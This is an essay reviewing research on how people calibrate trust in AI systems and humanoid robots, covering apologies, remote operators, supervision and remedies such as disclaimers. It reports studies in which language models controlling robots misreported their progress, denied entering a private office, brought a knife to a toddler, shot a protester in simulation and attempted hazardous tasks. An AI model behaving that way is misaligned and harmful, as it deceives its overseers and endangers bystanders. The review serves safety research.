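Suppose an AI system that reads X-rays is normally right 95% of the time, but a faulty update would cut this to 70%. Its supervisor thinks there is a 5% chance that it has had the faulty update. She is right 75% of the time on her own, and for each X-ray she must choose between her own answer and the system's. She then learns that the system has made several errors in a row. An error is six times as likely from the faulty version (30% against 5%), so each one multiplies the odds of a fault by six.

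| Errors in a row | Chance of a faulty update | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 94% |
| 1 | 24% | 89% |
| 2 | 65% | 79% |
| 3 | 92% | 72% |

The user should trust the system less after every error but keep using it until the third, when it becomes less accurate than she is. The system's face gives her no evidence about how far her trust should fall. If a friendly face leads her to forgive all three errors, she is overtrusting the system. If it makes her feel so let down by the first error that she stops using the system, she loses advice that is probably right 89% of the time.

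Errors may also be limited to certain conditions. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Someone who ignored SAM in all conditions after seeing it fail in fog would miss its correct advice in clear weather.

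Carter and colleagues expect unpredicted errors to damage trust more than predicted ones, because a person who can't tell when a system will fail has no reason to limit their doubts to particular cases. SAM advised students as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. There was no evidence that its appearance affected their trust, how accurately they used its advice or how confident they were when they accepted it. Its tone of voice did help when it rose for uncertain answers and fell for certain ones. Tones that rose and fell at random sounded more human than a monotone but didn't have the same benefit.

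### Blunders people see and errors they miss

The supervisor in the example learns about every error, but people who use AI systems often don't, and an error they don't notice can't reduce their trust.

Many researchers divide robot errors into social norm violations, such as interrupting someone, and technical failures, such as dropping an object. The distinction comes from *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, which examined recordings of robots making unplanned mistakes. According to *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, almost all studies of robot errors used technical failures. A false answer in a fluent, polite sentence doesn't fit easily into either category, because it looks to the user as if nothing has gone wrong.

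Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, show how an error can stay hidden in conversation. They recorded visitors to a Paris science museum talking to a Pepper robot, which displayed on its chest a transcript of what it had "heard". In two recordings that they analysed closely, people treated the robot's reply or gesture as appropriate until they read the transcript and saw that the robot had misheard them. They then decided that it had made a mistake. The same behaviour can therefore seem competent or faulty depending on what the user can see, though two recordings are not enough to establish how often this happens.

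Rudaz and Licoppe also warn that a transcript of what the robot heard could make a completed handshake seem like a failure to the person reading it. Revealing harmless errors may therefore reduce trust.

The expressive Pepper's interruptions and illogical arguments were easy to notice. In the drone task, however, people never learned which answers were right, and they went on deferring to a robot whose opinions were random. Trust may therefore depend more on how a system behaves in conversation than on its accuracy. A nurse may come to trust an avatar that listens politely and gives the wrong dose more than one that keeps interrupting her and gives the right dose. If newer systems interrupt less and stay on topic better, users will have fewer obvious reasons to doubt them, even if their factual errors are just as common.

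### Apologies, explanations and promises

A system that has lost someone's trust can try to regain it by apologizing. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise not to repeat the mistake and a request for forgiveness.

Reviews of the evidence don't fully agree on how well attempts to repair trust work. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes explanations, apologies and promises as consistently the most effective strategies, though they restore trust only partially. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, adding human-like repair attempts largely removed the differences in trust between the computer, the avatar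 and the human. Adding an apology may therefore support trust in a plain computer as much as adding a face would.

An apology can also make a machine seem more competent without making it any better at its job. Mirnig and colleagues describe an online survey by Lee and colleagues (2010) in which people thought a service robot was more competent if it apologised for a mistake. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside factors restored trust better than the other explanations did. If the real cause was a fault in the robot, that explanation would restore trust that the robot didn't deserve.

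Other experiments suggest that people keep some of their doubts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested a robot that apologised with facial expressions and sounds. People felt better about the interaction after the apologies, but their belief in the robot's reliability and capability recovered only partly. After as few as two errors, they were less willing to hand tasks back to it.

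*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective at restoring belief in a robot's ability as its failures accumulated. People lost more trust in the robot when it broke a promise than when it failed again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. The declining effect of apologies gives people some protection against a system that keeps apologising for the same error, but only if they notice the error each time.

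Trust can also recover because the system has improved. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Chang and colleagues of a wearable robot that helps people grasp objects. Users trusted it less after it made errors they could correct, and their trust returned once it worked reliably again. In Topoglu's thesis, where people teamed up with robots over four days, those who started with an error-prone robot and then switched to a good one reported more rapport with it.

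An apology helps users calibrate their trust if it contains true information about when the system will fail. A user who hears "I misread the label because the light was poor" knows to check the next label in poor light, but "I'm sorry, I'll do better" gives them nothing to act on. In the X-ray example, an apology after the third error would not change the 72% chance that the next answer is right. Removing the faulty update would raise that chance to 95%, and the supervisor could then resume using the system whether or not it had apologised.

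## Untrained people supervising language-model agents in human form

Unlike the supervisor in the X-ray example, someone who buys a humanoid robot to tidy the kitchen may discover its mistakes hours later or never, because the robot works while its owner does something else. Few owners will have been taught how it fails, and a shopper who walks past one in a store knows even less. These people may be the only ones close enough to stop the robot, whether or not the law makes them responsible for overseeing it.

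### Humanoids in homes and public places

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Companies are also trying humanoids in offices. The property company Mitsubishi Estate, for example, has put AgiBot humanoids to work in its Tokyo headquarters.

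Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were doing useful work. Customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment. Many people will therefore first see a humanoid in a show, which reveals little about how well it would do a task such as handling a hot pan.

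The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and was due to reach American homes at the end of 2026 (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). It is about 1.7 metres tall, has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). It also can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. These limits make a serious accident less likely, however capable the owner thinks the robot is.

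### Who is moving the robot

According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), 1X's website says that NEO "works autonomously by default". For a chore NEO hasn't been trained to do, the owner can book a human operator, whom 1X calls an Expert. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that these operators control the robot remotely through virtual-reality headsets, at times the owner has scheduled. Owners can keep the robot out of parts of the home, and the software can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them.

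Other accounts suggest that operators do much more of the work. Before NEO went on sale to homes, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of it at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need remote operation while its robots learn.

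Remote operation can mislead people about what a robot can do alone. Suppose a man watches his new humanoid do ten chores. An operator does eight of them, all well, and the software does the other two and gets one right. The man has seen nine successes out of ten, but if he then leaves the robot to work by itself, he is relying on a record that is mostly the operator's.

BGR reports that operators take over NEO only on request, so an owner who booked one should know when a person is controlling the robot. Visitors and people who have seen the robot only in videos are easier to mislead. In October 2026, Token Runner checked whether ten popular videos from robot makers, or the makers' own pages about them, stated that the robot was acting by itself. Three did, all from the American company Figure. One was partly labelled, five gave no information, and Token Runner couldn't check the last.

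People may also use a robot differently if they think a human controls it. In an experiment described in Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026), participants decided which casualties of a simulated disaster needed help first, while a robot gave them hints. The researchers told one group that a person was operating the robot remotely, another that it was an AI collaborator and a third that it was an AI competitor. The first group learned the most, and the second group was more inclined to blame the robot for failures.

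Hansol Rheem, who led the research, had expected people to learn more from a robot they thought was autonomous. He suggests that people expect AI to be nearly perfect and quickly lose trust when it gives them only a hint. The university's account includes no figures. The robot's hints were meant to be helpful, so the experiment doesn't show whether believing a robot is autonomous affects how well people catch bad advice.

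Owners could also supervise a robot less carefully if remote operators make them feel that a professional is always watching. 1X offers supervision by its Experts only at scheduled times, so an owner who assumes at other times that someone else would notice a mistake may leave the robot unsupervised.

### Fluent speech and physical skill

A cook who can clearly explain how to carve a chicken can probably carve one, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a humanoid robot, because different software may produce the explanation and the carving. According to the repair website iFixit, the humanoid robot NEO uses a large language model to talk to people and another AI model, Redwood, which 1X designed for the robot's body.

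Figure also divides the work between two systems. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, a slower system interprets scenes and spoken or written commands, and a fast one sends 200 movement commands a second to the robot's upper body. In a later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast system controls the whole body, including the legs and individual fingers, with help from a further layer that Figure trained entirely in simulation. A robot with this kind of design can interpret "put the glass on the shelf" correctly and still grip the glass too hard.

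One reason for the division is speed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could produce fewer than one. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to let the models catch up, no model ever got a humanoid to stand up from the ground. The models did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a separate program that already knew how to walk.

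The models also gave unreliable accounts of what they were doing. In tests with a real four-legged robot, Berman and colleagues asked models to walk it to a table about 25 feet away. Older models sometimes missed the table and reported getting nearer while the robot was moving away. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a small rubbish bin was safely to one side. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened. Someone who heard the model's reasoning read aloud without watching the robot would have had no reason to worry.

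*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a gap between what models say and what they do. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

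In 62 of 100 simulations of another situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Asking a robot what it did while its owner was out may therefore be a poor way to check on it. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the percentages don't measure how often such failures would happen in a real home.

Fluency isn't completely uninformative. Berman and colleagues found that newer language models are better at controlling robots, and a robot that can't follow a sentence will probably do the wrong chore. The trouble is that almost any robot with a modern language model speaks well. Suppose 95% of physically capable humanoids are fluent, and so are 90% of clumsy ones. If a buyer starts out thinking that a robot is as likely to be capable as clumsy, hearing it speak fluently should raise the chance that it is capable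 only from 50% to about 51%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

A buyer who has a pleasant conversation with a robot and comes away sure that it can unload a dishwasher has much less evidence of that ability than they think.

### Watching, recognising and intervening

To catch an error, a supervisor must be watching when it happens, recognise it as an error and stop or correct the robot in time. Human likeness could affect each of these differently.

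People who buy a household robot usually want to stop thinking about the chore, so they will miss many errors whatever the robot looks like. A human-like body could make this worse if it leads them to think the robot needs less checking. In a study by Ullrich and colleagues, people imagined being on safari while a robot fed the cat, and they checked on it less often as it continued to do well. People might become confident in a humanoid sooner. A human-like body could also attract attention, at least while it is new, but so can a robot without one. When the company Andon Labs put a language model in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, its staff found simply watching it "emotionally compelling", according to Futurism's *Robot Meltdown*.

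Some errors are easy to recognise, such as dropping a plate, but others depend on the situation. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Similarly, a humanoid carrying a knife smoothly across a kitchen looks competent to an observer who hasn't noticed that it is heading for a toddler. An observer who thinks the robot understands what it is doing may also assume it has a good reason, as some people may have done when a robot asked them to throw books away.

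A person who has recognised an error may still hesitate to intervene, perhaps because interrupting something with a face feels rude or because they don't know how to stop it. They may also have very little time. In an Anthropic experiment, volunteers with help from Claude programmed a four-legged robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds, not realising that another team's table was less than five metres away. The people at that table had under five seconds to notice the robot, understand that it wasn't going to stop, and act. People have longer to react to a slow machine such as NEO.

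An invented example shows how small losses at different steps add up. With a plain robot in her kitchen, a woman has a 0.8 chance of watching when it makes an error, a 0.7 chance of recognising an error she sees and a 0.9 chance of stopping one she has recognised. With a humanoid, she watches less because she trusts it more, and she more often gives it the benefit of the doubt when she sees an error. Once she recognises an error, she is just as quick to stop it.

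| | Plain machine | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of watching | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of recognising an error she sees | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Chance of stopping an error she recognises | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Errors caught | 50% | 30% |

Each step is possible only if the one before it succeeded, so the chances multiply. Of every 100 errors the plain machine makes, she sees 80, recognises 56 and stops about 50. With the humanoid, she sees 60, recognises 33 and stops about 30. Faster reactions would hardly help, because even if she stopped every error she recognised, she would stop only 33 of the humanoid's 100.

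These numbers are made up, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The drone experiments measured how often people accepted a robot's wrong opinions, the evacuation experiments measured how often people followed a robot into danger, and Rheem's triage experiment measured learning and blame. None measured how many errors untrained people missed while supervising a robot at work. The conclusion that a human-like body would make owners worse supervisors is therefore an inference from related experiments, and the size of any effect is unknown.

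New products could make a direct test easier. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a head-only version of NEO that sits on a mantelpiece and controls household devices. If the head and the full robot run the same assistant, researchers could have both make the same planned mistakes with the lights and heating. They could use an eye tracker to record whether owners were watching, ask owners to press a button when they noticed a mistake, and time how long they took to correct it. Running the test with both new owners and trained operators would also show how much training helps.

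### How language models behave when they control robots

How much supervision a humanoid needs depends on what its software will do when something unexpected happens. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested this in November 2026 with a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. A language model, whose only task was to deliver a package, received an image from the robot's camera at each step and chose the robot's next action.

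In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Nobody had asked the robot to act as a guard, though some people might defend shooting a violent attacker. The other three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone.

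These robots differed only in their software, so a bystander could not have told by looking at one whether it was likely to shoot, and giving it a kinder face would not have changed that. Even a model that never shot in 30 runs of a scene could have a true shooting rate there as high as about 12% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Tests on real machines also show that a model can be careful about one danger and careless about another. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems controlled a pair of robot arms. It gave each system five hazardous instructions 20 times, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports the results:

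| System | Refusals on safety grounds, out of 100 | Hazardous tasks completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 97 of its 100 trials, a result also reported in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 refused every time the instruction was to stab a baby doll, but never refused on safety grounds in the other 80 trials. When told to pour the contents of containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup, it didn't refuse once, and it completed the task four times. An owner who saw it refuse to stab the doll might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it understood danger and would object to other harmful instructions.

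Untrained people are especially likely to give a dangerous instruction without realising it. Someone who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia produce a poisonous gas might tell a humanoid to use both on the bathroom floor. A human cleaner would probably object, so if the robot complies without objecting, its owner may assume the mixture is safe. A human-like body could strengthen the expectation that the robot would object to a dangerous instruction, though RoboHarm used only robot arms and didn't test what observers thought.

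A clumsy system can also look cautious. MolmoAct2, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, left 94 of its 100 tasks unfinished, but it could not refuse in words. According to Popular AI, much of its poor performance came from an inability to follow instructions. Someone watching the arms stop short of the toaster could easily think the robot had recognised the danger, and then be unprepared when an updated version completed the task.

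RoboHarm used only one wording for each instruction, and its records don't show whether every appliance was switched on or what every container held. Its results describe what the systems tried to do in five scenes and can't be used to calculate an accident rate. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes an older study that had similarly poor results with other dangers. It tested language models for robots in situations such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home. The instructions involved physical harm, abuse or illegal behaviour, and every model failed.

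### What bystanders have to judge

In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (June 2026), Ulanoff described a video of a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest and argued that people should keep robots away from children until the machines are safe.

A parent at an event like this has to judge how close a child can stand. The parent can assume that an adult stranger will notice a nearby child and take care not to kick. They may assume the same of a humanoid because it has a head and legs, but its shape doesn't show whether it has detected the child or can stop its leg in time. The parent also may not know whether the robot is following a fixed routine, acting on its own software or obeying an operator, and so whom to alert. One video can't show how often humanoids hurt people or whether the child's family had misjudged the robot.

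A mishap with a four-legged robot shows how hard such judgements can be. When Berman and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast on the walk to the table, the robot was facing a glass door. The model saw the table's reflection in the glass and sent the robot charging at the door, and the researchers had to stop it. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake in a familiar office, so someone who predicted the robot's behaviour by imagining what a person would do would not have foreseen it. The researchers were ready to step in because they knew the robot might go wrong, but most people in a shop would not be.

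### Reasons to worry less

Many people don't trust humanoids at first. *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises a Forbes survey in which 78% of respondents were detractors who saw humanoids as more threatening than helpful. Safety and job losses were among their main concerns. People who feel this way may watch a humanoid more closely than they would a plain machine, which would raise the first chance in the kitchen example instead of lowering it.

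That protection may not last. Of the few respondents who had met a humanoid, 88% called the experience positive, and their interest in buying one was three times as high. People who already liked robots may have been more likely to seek one out, so the survey can't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind. If they did, people would lose much of their wariness at about the time they began to live with a humanoid. Wariness is also different from doubt about competence, since someone who fears that a robot will take their job may think it is very capable.

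Designers also have a reason not to make robots as human-like as possible. Katharina Kühne and colleagues argue in a theoretical article for *Science Robotics* that people respond best to moderately human-like robots and may reject very human-like ones that disappoint them (summarised in Universität Potsdam's *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?*, 2026). Such rejection would limit overtrust, but only after the robot had visibly failed.

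A familiar body might also make errors easier to recognise. After a lifetime of watching other people move, we can often tell which cup a hand is reaching for before it arrives. If a humanoid moves in the same way, its owner could see that it is about to pick up the wrong cup and speak up. Suppose this raised the woman's chance of recognising an error from 0.55 to 0.85. She would then catch about 46% of the humanoid's errors, almost as many as with the plain machine, even though she watched it less. The benefit would be greatest for errors of movement, because seeing which bottle a hand is reaching for doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the bottle contains the wrong medicine.

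The most important counterargument is that people should rely more on a capable robot. In the kitchen example, the woman misses about 50% of the plain machine's errors and 70% of the humanoid's. If the humanoid made about 30% fewer errors, she would miss about the same number from each. An improvement of that size is plausible, because Token Runner reports that Figure found a new training method raised its robot's success rate from 9% to 56% in 30 homes the robot had never seen, which cut failures by about half. Figure counts a trial as a failure if a person has to step in for safety, but a robot that leaves the laundry unfolded has also failed, so halving all failures might not halve the dangerous ones.

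Supervisors can also do harm by intervening too often. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a program that controlled a robot arm. The models could accept, change or replace each movement. On tasks the program knew, every model got worse results than the program got alone. Claude Mythos Preview was one of the strongest models they tested, but it did worse here than two older Claude models because it overruled the program too often. On new tasks that the program couldn't do alone, however, its interventions led to success a significant part of the time. A human supervisor could make the same mistake by stopping a competent robot whenever it did something unfamiliar.

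An owner can't tell from a humanoid body how well the robot will do a chore, because the robot may improve overnight with a software update, or move from chores it has practised to ones it hasn't, without looking any different. In the simulated emergencies, 69% of people followed the humanoid and 49% followed the other robot, although both were equally bad guides. Relying more on a better robot makes sense if the owner has seen how well it does that kind of chore by itself.

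## Ways to keep trust in line with ability

A good remedy for overtrust leads people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Many remedies only make people more cautious about everything. In signal detection terms, they raise the threshold for accepting advice but don't improve sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong. Extra caution can be worthwhile when errors are dangerous, but it leads people to reject some correct advice.

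*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes an extreme example, a chatbot called CASELy that asks people questions about what they have told it and refuses to recommend or interpret anything. This protects users from wrong advice but also denies them advice that would have helped. That may suit personal reflection, but a hospital avatar has to answer medical questions.

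### Plainer wording, faces and bodies

The simplest remedy is to remove human-like cues, but this can help only if the cues were causing overtrust. In casual conversation with a text chatbot, they may not be. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The plainest version had a robot emoji and gave quick, factual replies. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, wrote informally and tried to build a relationship.

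People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not reliably more competent or intelligent. In an investment game, they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002), and the results rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. The competence ratings are more relevant here because the game mainly tests whether people expect fair treatment. Neither measure shows what would happen with a voice, a body or a medical question.

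The averages may also hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised reported trust in Brazil, while one human-like version lowered it in Japan. Only about 100 people per country used each version, so these results are tentative.

Changing a chatbot's picture may not make it seem less human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared combinations of photo, name and writing style. An agent with a human photo and name seemed more human when it wrote like a person than when it wrote like a machine (d = 0.41). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends paying attention to language, because empathetic remarks can make a system seem more competent and unhedged statements can make it sound certain.

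Making a robot's body less human-like might do more to prevent excessive trust, since fewer people followed the less human-like robot towards danger in the simulated emergencies. But it might also lead more people to ignore good directions, which that experiment didn't test.

### Why general warnings often fail

Companies can easily add a warning that their AI makes mistakes. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients from written descriptions and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other possible diagnosis. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

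The students rarely took ChatGPT's advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, following the advice also wasn't clearly a mistake. The warning had little effect on these already sceptical students, but people who trust AI more might respond differently.

People in the drone experiments deferred much more, and they still followed a robot that had called itself fallible. One reason may be that people can't tell from "I can be wrong" when the robot is wrong. Suppose a woman thinks she remembers photographs correctly 55% of the time and the robot is right 80% of the time. She already accepts that the robot makes mistakes, so hearing this from the robot gives her no reason to prefer her own answer. She would need evidence that the robot was less accurate than she thought, or that it was likely to be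 wrong about the photograph in question.

In *Study* (2024), a UC Merced news release about the experiments, Colin Holbrook recommends "a consistent application of doubt". That would have helped in the drone task, where the robot's opinions were random. But when a system is reliable, doubting every answer equally makes people reject good advice too.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false information from AI. It finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising.

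One experiment did find a benefit from a general warning. Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave about 400 people difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half the advice was right. Some saw ordinary advice, while others saw one of three altered versions. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two columns give values calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

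| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

The disclaimer made people accept less wrong advice but no less right advice, as a good remedy should. Highlighting mostly made people reject more of both. The disclaimer also told people what to do, beginning "Remember to verify this information", which may explain why it worked better than a bare statement that mistakes are possible.

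But this result needs replication. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, across different tasks and definitions of reliance, and only the disclaimer's benefit on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer didn't reliably improve that ratio when people estimated how many objects were in a picture. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer.

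### Confidence shown case by case

If a system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, showing its confidence in each answer tells people which answers to check. *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways for a robot arm to do this. The 36 participants were told that a factory fault might have damaged some pills. The arm picked up each box and showed how confident it was that the pills were undamaged, and the participant then shipped it or sent it for further testing.

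For half the participants, a screen on the robot arm displayed its confidence as a group of pill-box icons. For the others, the arm showed low confidence by hovering above a box for up to six seconds and carrying it more slowly. People in both groups responded to the differences, shipping an average of 8.4 packages out of ten when the robot was fully confident and 1.9 when its confidence was mostly low.

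Across all confidence levels, people shipped 7.0 out of ten packages with the hesitating arm and 4.7 with the screen. This suggests that hesitation made people more willing to ship in general. The arm's hesitation was also harder to read than the icons. In a preliminary test, people who watched videos of the arm correctly identified its confidence level 67% of the time from its movements and 79% from the icons.

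Participants overestimated the robot's confidence when it was low. It averaged roughly 35% in those batches, but they estimated it at 48% with the screen and 54% with the hesitating arm. The experiment also had no intact or damaged pills for people to identify. The researchers counted shipping a batch as correct only when the robot was 100% confident, so the results measure how people used its confidence, not how many real errors they caught.

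A robot can also show what it is about to do. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot that tried to work out which object they wanted. When the robot told them its guess, its goals matched theirs better and they had to correct it less often. For a household humanoid, a spoken "I'm taking the blue bottle" could give the owner time to object before the robot reaches for it. But this only works if the owner is listening and knows the blue bottle is the wrong one.

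### When explanations make people less careful

An explanation should help people spot mistakes by letting them check the system's reasoning, but it can also make the system seem more competent even when no one checks.

In a virtual office experiment, Nayyar and colleagues showed how easily this happens. A robot led people to a meeting by a roundabout route. When an emergency began, it pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. The researchers assigned 240 people to four groups and had the robot show each group a different message. They took the figure for a robot with no message from an earlier experiment.

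| Robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asked people to follow | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | About 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The robot persuaded more people by claiming to know the closest exit than by only asking them to follow, even though both exits were equally far away and it had just got lost. Saying "Because I am a robot" gave people no useful information, and its effect could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a longer explanation describing the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded no more people than a short one, but added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

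The robot's exit was as close as the crowd's, so following the robot wasn't an error. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can make people more compliant, but it doesn't show whether they help people tell good directions from bad ones.

Explanations can also reduce supervision directly. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people worked on a task while supervising an unfamiliar robot. Those who had heard its behaviour explained concentrated more on their own task at first, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference faded over repeated trials. Participants couldn't identify the changes in their own trust, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

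Explanations seem to help more when they make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers from language models, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. For example, a fluent paragraph about why a dose is sensible may only reassure a patient, but a link to the hospital leaflet page that gives the dose lets the patient check it.

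An assistant could also give reasons against its own answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one that offers a counterargument when the user's trust is high and a supporting argument when it is low. This should help when the user's trust is mistaken, but a good counterargument could also talk a user out of trusting a correct answer.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

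In two ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its level of confidence. In the three forcing designs, they had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Some people did the task without AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
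| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions but didn't raise their overall score. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve the overall score only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. It could still be worth using with a more accurate AI where errors are dangerous.

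The results didn't differ reliably between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Answering first isn't enough by itself, since people in the drone task did so and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed.

People also liked the more effective forcing designs less, which gives companies a reason not to use them. Buçinca and colleagues found that, on average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, though the gap depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the first group's success at finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, while the others' rose from 9% to 26%.

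Forcing is easier to apply to advice than to a robot's movements. An owner can't approve every step of loading a dishwasher, but a humanoid could stop and wait for an answer before a few dangerous actions, such as using bleach or carrying a knife near a child.

### Feedback and practice with failures

People need to find out when a system has been wrong before they can learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. In the first four conversations, some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

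When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record later persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, which was not a reliable difference. People evidently couldn't judge the models' records from the conversations alone.

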